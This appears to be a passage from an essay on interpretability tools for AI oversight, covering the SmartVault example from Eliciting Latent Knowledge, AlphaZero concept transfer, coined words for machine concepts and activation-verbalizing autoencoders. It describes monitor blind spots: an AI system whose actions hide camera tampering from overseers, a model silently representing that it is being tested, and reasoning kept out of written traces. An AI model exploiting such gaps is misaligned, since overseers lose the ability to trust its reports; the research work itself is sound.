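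A dictionary can be more useful when the overseer has no examples of the inputs to catch. *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) describes detectors that learn only from safe texts and flag inputs that look unusual. Switching one of them from activations to SAE latents raised its average AUC from 0.692 to 0.806 in models with at least eight billion parameters. Such a detector doesn't need a complete list of a concept's children, but a flag shows only that an input is unusual, so the overseer still has to check whether the input is about that concept.

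## What if a model tracks something for which humans have no category?

Monitors built on probes or labelled latents start from a concept that somebody has named. But a model might predict well using categories that don't translate simply into human ones. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) describes how this could mislead an overseer even about a fact as simple as whether a diamond is still in a room.

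### The translation problem

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" gives the example of the SmartVault, a building full of sensors and machinery that an AI system operates to protect a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, takes a camera recording and a proposed series of actions, and predicts what the camera will show next. The system then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some actions might let a robber take the diamond while the camera goes on showing it. To predict that video correctly, the predictor has to represent the tampering somehow, but people watching the video wouldn't see it.

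One remedy is to train a reporter, an extra component that answers questions using the predictor's internal computation. Training could produce a direct translator, which works out from the predictor's variables whether the diamond is there, or a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe.

| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: is the diamond there? | Human simulator: is the diamond there? |
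|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| Clumsy theft | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| Theft with hidden tampering | Diamond | No | Yes |

The reporters give different answers only when the tampering is hidden. People can't label those cases correctly and so can't include them in the training data, which means training doesn't favor the direct translator.

How hard it is to translate depends on the predictor's categories. If it records what is at every point in space, a simple rule can find the diamond's location and check whether it is inside the room. The predictor might instead model the world at a higher level than people do, for instance by tracking how ideas spread through a society without representing any individual's beliefs. Christiano and colleagues worry most about "messy" mismatches, where the predictor's variables are neither finer nor coarser than human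 concepts. Finer or coarser categories would still fit below or above human ones in a taxonomy, but messy ones would cut across it.

Penalizing complex reporters favours the translator only if its rules for each concept are, in total, simpler than the model of human reasoning that a human simulator has to contain. That model has a fixed size, but the translation rules can get longer as the predictor grows, so for a large enough predictor the penalty would favour the simulator. Christiano and colleagues are more hopeful about penalizing computation time, since a translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, though they describe ways for this to fail too. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples show that a method could fail but don't establish that it would fail on a real model.

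### Do models converge on human categories?

Translation would be easier if capable models ended up with human categories. The natural abstraction hypothesis, associated with the alignment researcher John Wentworth, holds that the structure of the world makes some summaries of it more useful than others. A gas has countless molecules, but most of what can be predicted about it from a distance depends on a few quantities such as temperature and pressure, so any good predictor would benefit from representing them. The Platonic representation hypothesis, which Minyoung Huh and co-workers proposed in 2024, holds that the representations of different networks become more alike as the networks improve, because all of them model the same reality. Its supporters cite evidence that better language models represent the similarities between things more like image models do.

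Language models are a poor test of convergence on human categories because they learn from human writing. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, is a better test because it learned chess by playing against itself, without seeing human games or being rewarded for playing like a human. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that probes could still predict many human chess concepts from the network's activations. A method that used no human labels also found several factors that people could interpret. This suggests that learning the game is enough to produce some of the categories that human players use. AlphaZero may also have categories that humans lack, which the probes would miss because they were trained to detect human concepts.

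Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, argue that the gap between human and model concepts will widen. They say models seemed to approach human understanding because they were approaching human ability, and models that surpass people will need concepts people lack. They also point out that changing one meaningless word in a prompt can drastically change the response, for no reason people can follow. This is weaker evidence, because the sensitivity might be a simple error rather than a sign of an unfamiliar concept.

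Both sides could be partly right, because a model could have all the human categories and others too. If the SmartVault's predictor had a variable for "the diamond is in the room", a reporter could read that variable regardless of what else the predictor represented. But explaining why the system chose a particular action might require the categories humans lack.

### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

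Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for categories of this kind. AlphaZero combines a network, which suggests moves and evaluates positions, with a search through possible continuations. The researchers compared the continuation that AlphaZero preferred with worse ones from the same search, and looked for a vector v that separates them:

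minimize |v₁| + |v₂| + |v₃| + …

such that v · z⁺(t) ≥ v · z⁻(t) at every step t

Here z⁺(t) is the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻(t) is the activation after t moves of a worse one. The vector therefore represents something that the preferred plan has more of. For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed. (A vector of zeros would satisfy these conditions, so a usable version also needs a minimum gap.)

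Many such vectors represent familiar ideas or fit only one position. To remove them, the researchers first tested whether each concept was teachable. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the final version's move in positions exemplifying the concept. They trained it on some of these positions and tested it on others. This eliminated 97.6% of the concepts. They then compared activations from AlphaZero's games with activations from human games, and kept a vector only if the main directions in AlphaZero's activations reconstructed it better than those in the human ones. That eliminated 27.1% of the rest, leaving about 18 of every 1,000 candidates.

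The novelty test is indirect. In one late layer, activations from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269 dimensions, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games. But a concept that people would understand at once could still pass the test because they rarely reach the positions where it matters.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then tried to solve puzzles based on 13 of the concepts. They studied AlphaZero's continuations for these puzzles, then tried new puzzles based on the same concepts. A solution counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

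| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25%) to 24 of 51 (47%). Scores rose on eight concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

The statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12. But every change is a whole number of puzzles. If eight increases, three ties and two decreases average 0.85, the usual standard error across concepts must be at least about 0.32, which makes the gain less than three standard errors rather than seven. The researchers also acknowledge that the lesson may have primed the players to look for counterintuitive moves in general. New puzzles based on concepts the players had not studied would have helped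 to test this.

In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it two squares further, provoking a pawn move that weakened the black king's position, and then brought it back to that square. In one continuation, White can profitably sacrifice the queen because of this weakness. The grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. The study's preprint, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), also describes a failure. For the concept of giving up pieces for space, a grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in a puzzle before the lesson but rejected AlphaZero's move in a new puzzle afterwards.

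Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are familiar ideas. The researchers suspect that AlphaZero differs from people in when it considers such ideas relevant, because it never learned the rules of thumb that human players follow. If so, the mismatch is more in how the concepts combine than in the individual concepts. The players learned from examples, without a name or description, and the researchers say such concepts are hard to label without oversimplifying. In chess, a strong program can show which move was better, but an overseer may not have such a check elsewhere.

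### New words for machine concepts

Hewitt and colleagues propose coining new words for machine concepts. A familiar label encourages people to assume that the model's concept is the same as theirs, while a label such as "sentiment-M" reminds them that it may differ. People can also use the new word in sentences, combining it with "very" or "not" to see what the model does.

To create such a word, they add an entry to the model's vocabulary and give it a vector. They then train only this vector, on prompts that contain the word and on pairs of preferred and rejected responses. Nothing else in the model changes, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word is absent.

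Two of the three experiments use a new word to teach Gemma a human concept. One word made Gemma much more likely to write responses of a requested length. The other made its responses more varied in a test where it had to guess a number from 1 to 9. Random guessing finds the number within ten attempts 69% of the time. Without the new word, Gemma favored 5 and 7 so heavily that it had only about a 20% chance of finding the number even after 100 attempts. The word raised that chance considerably.

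The third experiment passes a concept from machine to human. The researchers had Gemma score its own responses and trained a word on the contrast between the best and the worst. When asked for responses that were "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma scored an average of 3.8 out of 5, compared with 3.2 when asked for "extremely not" good ones. The negated word led Gemma to refuse a request for a tiramisu recipe, which is consistent with the low scores it gives refusals. The refusal is a clue to Gemma's standard, but people still have to work out the word's meaning from examples.

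In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization* (Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues, 2025), the researchers asked a model to define its new words, then replaced each word in the prompt with its definition to test whether the effect was the same. For seven concepts, including flattery and short answers, the new words moved Gemma 3 4B an average of 92% of the way from its normal behaviour to that of the training examples. Long definitions moved it 83% of the way, and the best single-word synonyms 39%. For a word that made the model use "like" more often, the long definition moved it only 32% of the way, while the word itself moved it 103%.

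A definition can also produce the intended behavior in a model and still mislead people. Gemma gave "lack" as one synonym for a new word meaning "answer in a single sentence". Asking Gemma for "a lack answer" reduced its average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request reduced the median response of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had never been trained on the new word, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such words machine-only synonyms. Here two models converge on a meaning that people don't share, but both come from Google and may have learned the association from similar data.

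### How automatic labels hide a mismatch

A language model can label a latent from the texts that activate it most, and researchers can score that label automatically. Another model uses the label to predict how active the latent will be on other texts, and the score reflects how well the predictions match the latent's actual activity.

A labeller that looks for the nearest familiar word can get a high score even when the word is wrong. Suppose a latent groups birds with angels, as one image latent did. It is active on 90 texts about birds and 10 about angels, and inactive on 900 other texts. The label "birds" is right about 990 of the 1,000 texts, and its predictions have a 0.94 correlation with the latent's activity, so the ten texts about angels look like noise.

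The label also implies a place in the human taxonomy. An overseer who reads "birds" will assume that the latent activates only on animals, but it also activates on angels. "Things with feathered wings" would be a better label, but some categories may have no such phrase. A low score could mean either that the latent is meaningless or that the labeller has no words for what it represents. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) adds that a label may predict well on one set of texts but fail when the data change.

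It would help to publish a label's failures alongside its score, especially the inputs that strongly activate the latent but don't fit the label. If the failures have something in common, a neutral name such as "latent 4,012" would be safer than "birds" until someone works out what they share.

### Turning activations into text

Newer methods describe an activation directly, without a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, use two language models. A verbalizer receives an activation h and writes a text z about it. A reconstructor receives only the text and tries to rebuild the activation. Training lowers the average squared error:

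loss = ‖h − reconstructor(z)‖²

Both start as copies of the model under study. They first learn from activations paired with Claude's summaries of the preceding text. The explanations can combine any number of ideas in a sentence, so they don't depend on how a dictionary divides up concepts, and they can mention things nobody thought to look for. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the explanations revealed cases where the model represented that it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods.

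Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from its earlier goal of breaking models down completely into interpretable parts to research likely to help AI safety work within about 18 months. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that one reason is that more of a model's thinking may happen outside its written reasoning. For example, Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Lindsey writes that this concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitoring that inspects activations directly.

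But a verbalizer's explanations can contain false statements. According to *From Correlation to Cause* (2026), the rate of verifiably false claims about the input does not fall with training. Chen (2026) found in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* that as training goes on, explanations become more useful for predicting the model's behaviour but also include more unsupported details.

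Part of the cause may be that the loss rewards only a single best guess. Suppose each activation is a single number. One explanation fits activations that are −1 or 1, equally often. Another fits activations that are 0 three quarters of the time, and −2 or 2 an eighth of the time each. The best guess for both is 0, with an average squared error of 1, so they get the same loss even though they describe different distributions. Chen instead trained the verbalizer with a model of all the activations that fit an explanation. This kept the gains in usefulness and slowed the growth of unsupported details. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, also reduced false claims, with extensions that use information from several layers and positions. In their tests, which include catching a silent fabrication, long training sometimes made the explanations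 worse.

Explanations can also leave things out. If an activation is a + 0.1u, where a and u are perpendicular vectors of length one, an explanation that omits u misses only about 1% of the activation's squared length. The loss hardly changes, even if u represents the one thing the overseer needs to know.

Unfamiliar concepts create a further risk, because the training doesn't explicitly reward text that people can understand. If the verbalizer used "lack" to mean brevity and the reconstructor read it the same way, the activation would be rebuilt correctly but a human reader would be misled. One test would be to paraphrase the explanation, since a private meaning would probably be lost. The initial training on summaries makes ordinary English more likely, but it also resembles the training of a human simulator. An activation depends heavily on the preceding text, so a good summary of that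 text can help rebuild the activation without showing how the model represents the situation. Cases where Claude represented a test without mentioning it are evidence that the explanations can do more than summarize the text.

Free text is also hard to arrange into a hierarchy. An explanation might use the word "animal" for one text about an owl and "bird" for the next, and the difference could come from the wording rather than the model. Hewitt and colleagues accept that any machine concept may have a long description, but argue that people need a short word for it to use it repeatedly and combine it with other concepts. Likewise, to test whether one unfamiliar category includes another, an overseer would need a fixed detector for each, such as a latent. The generated text could help the overseer work out what the detectors respond to.
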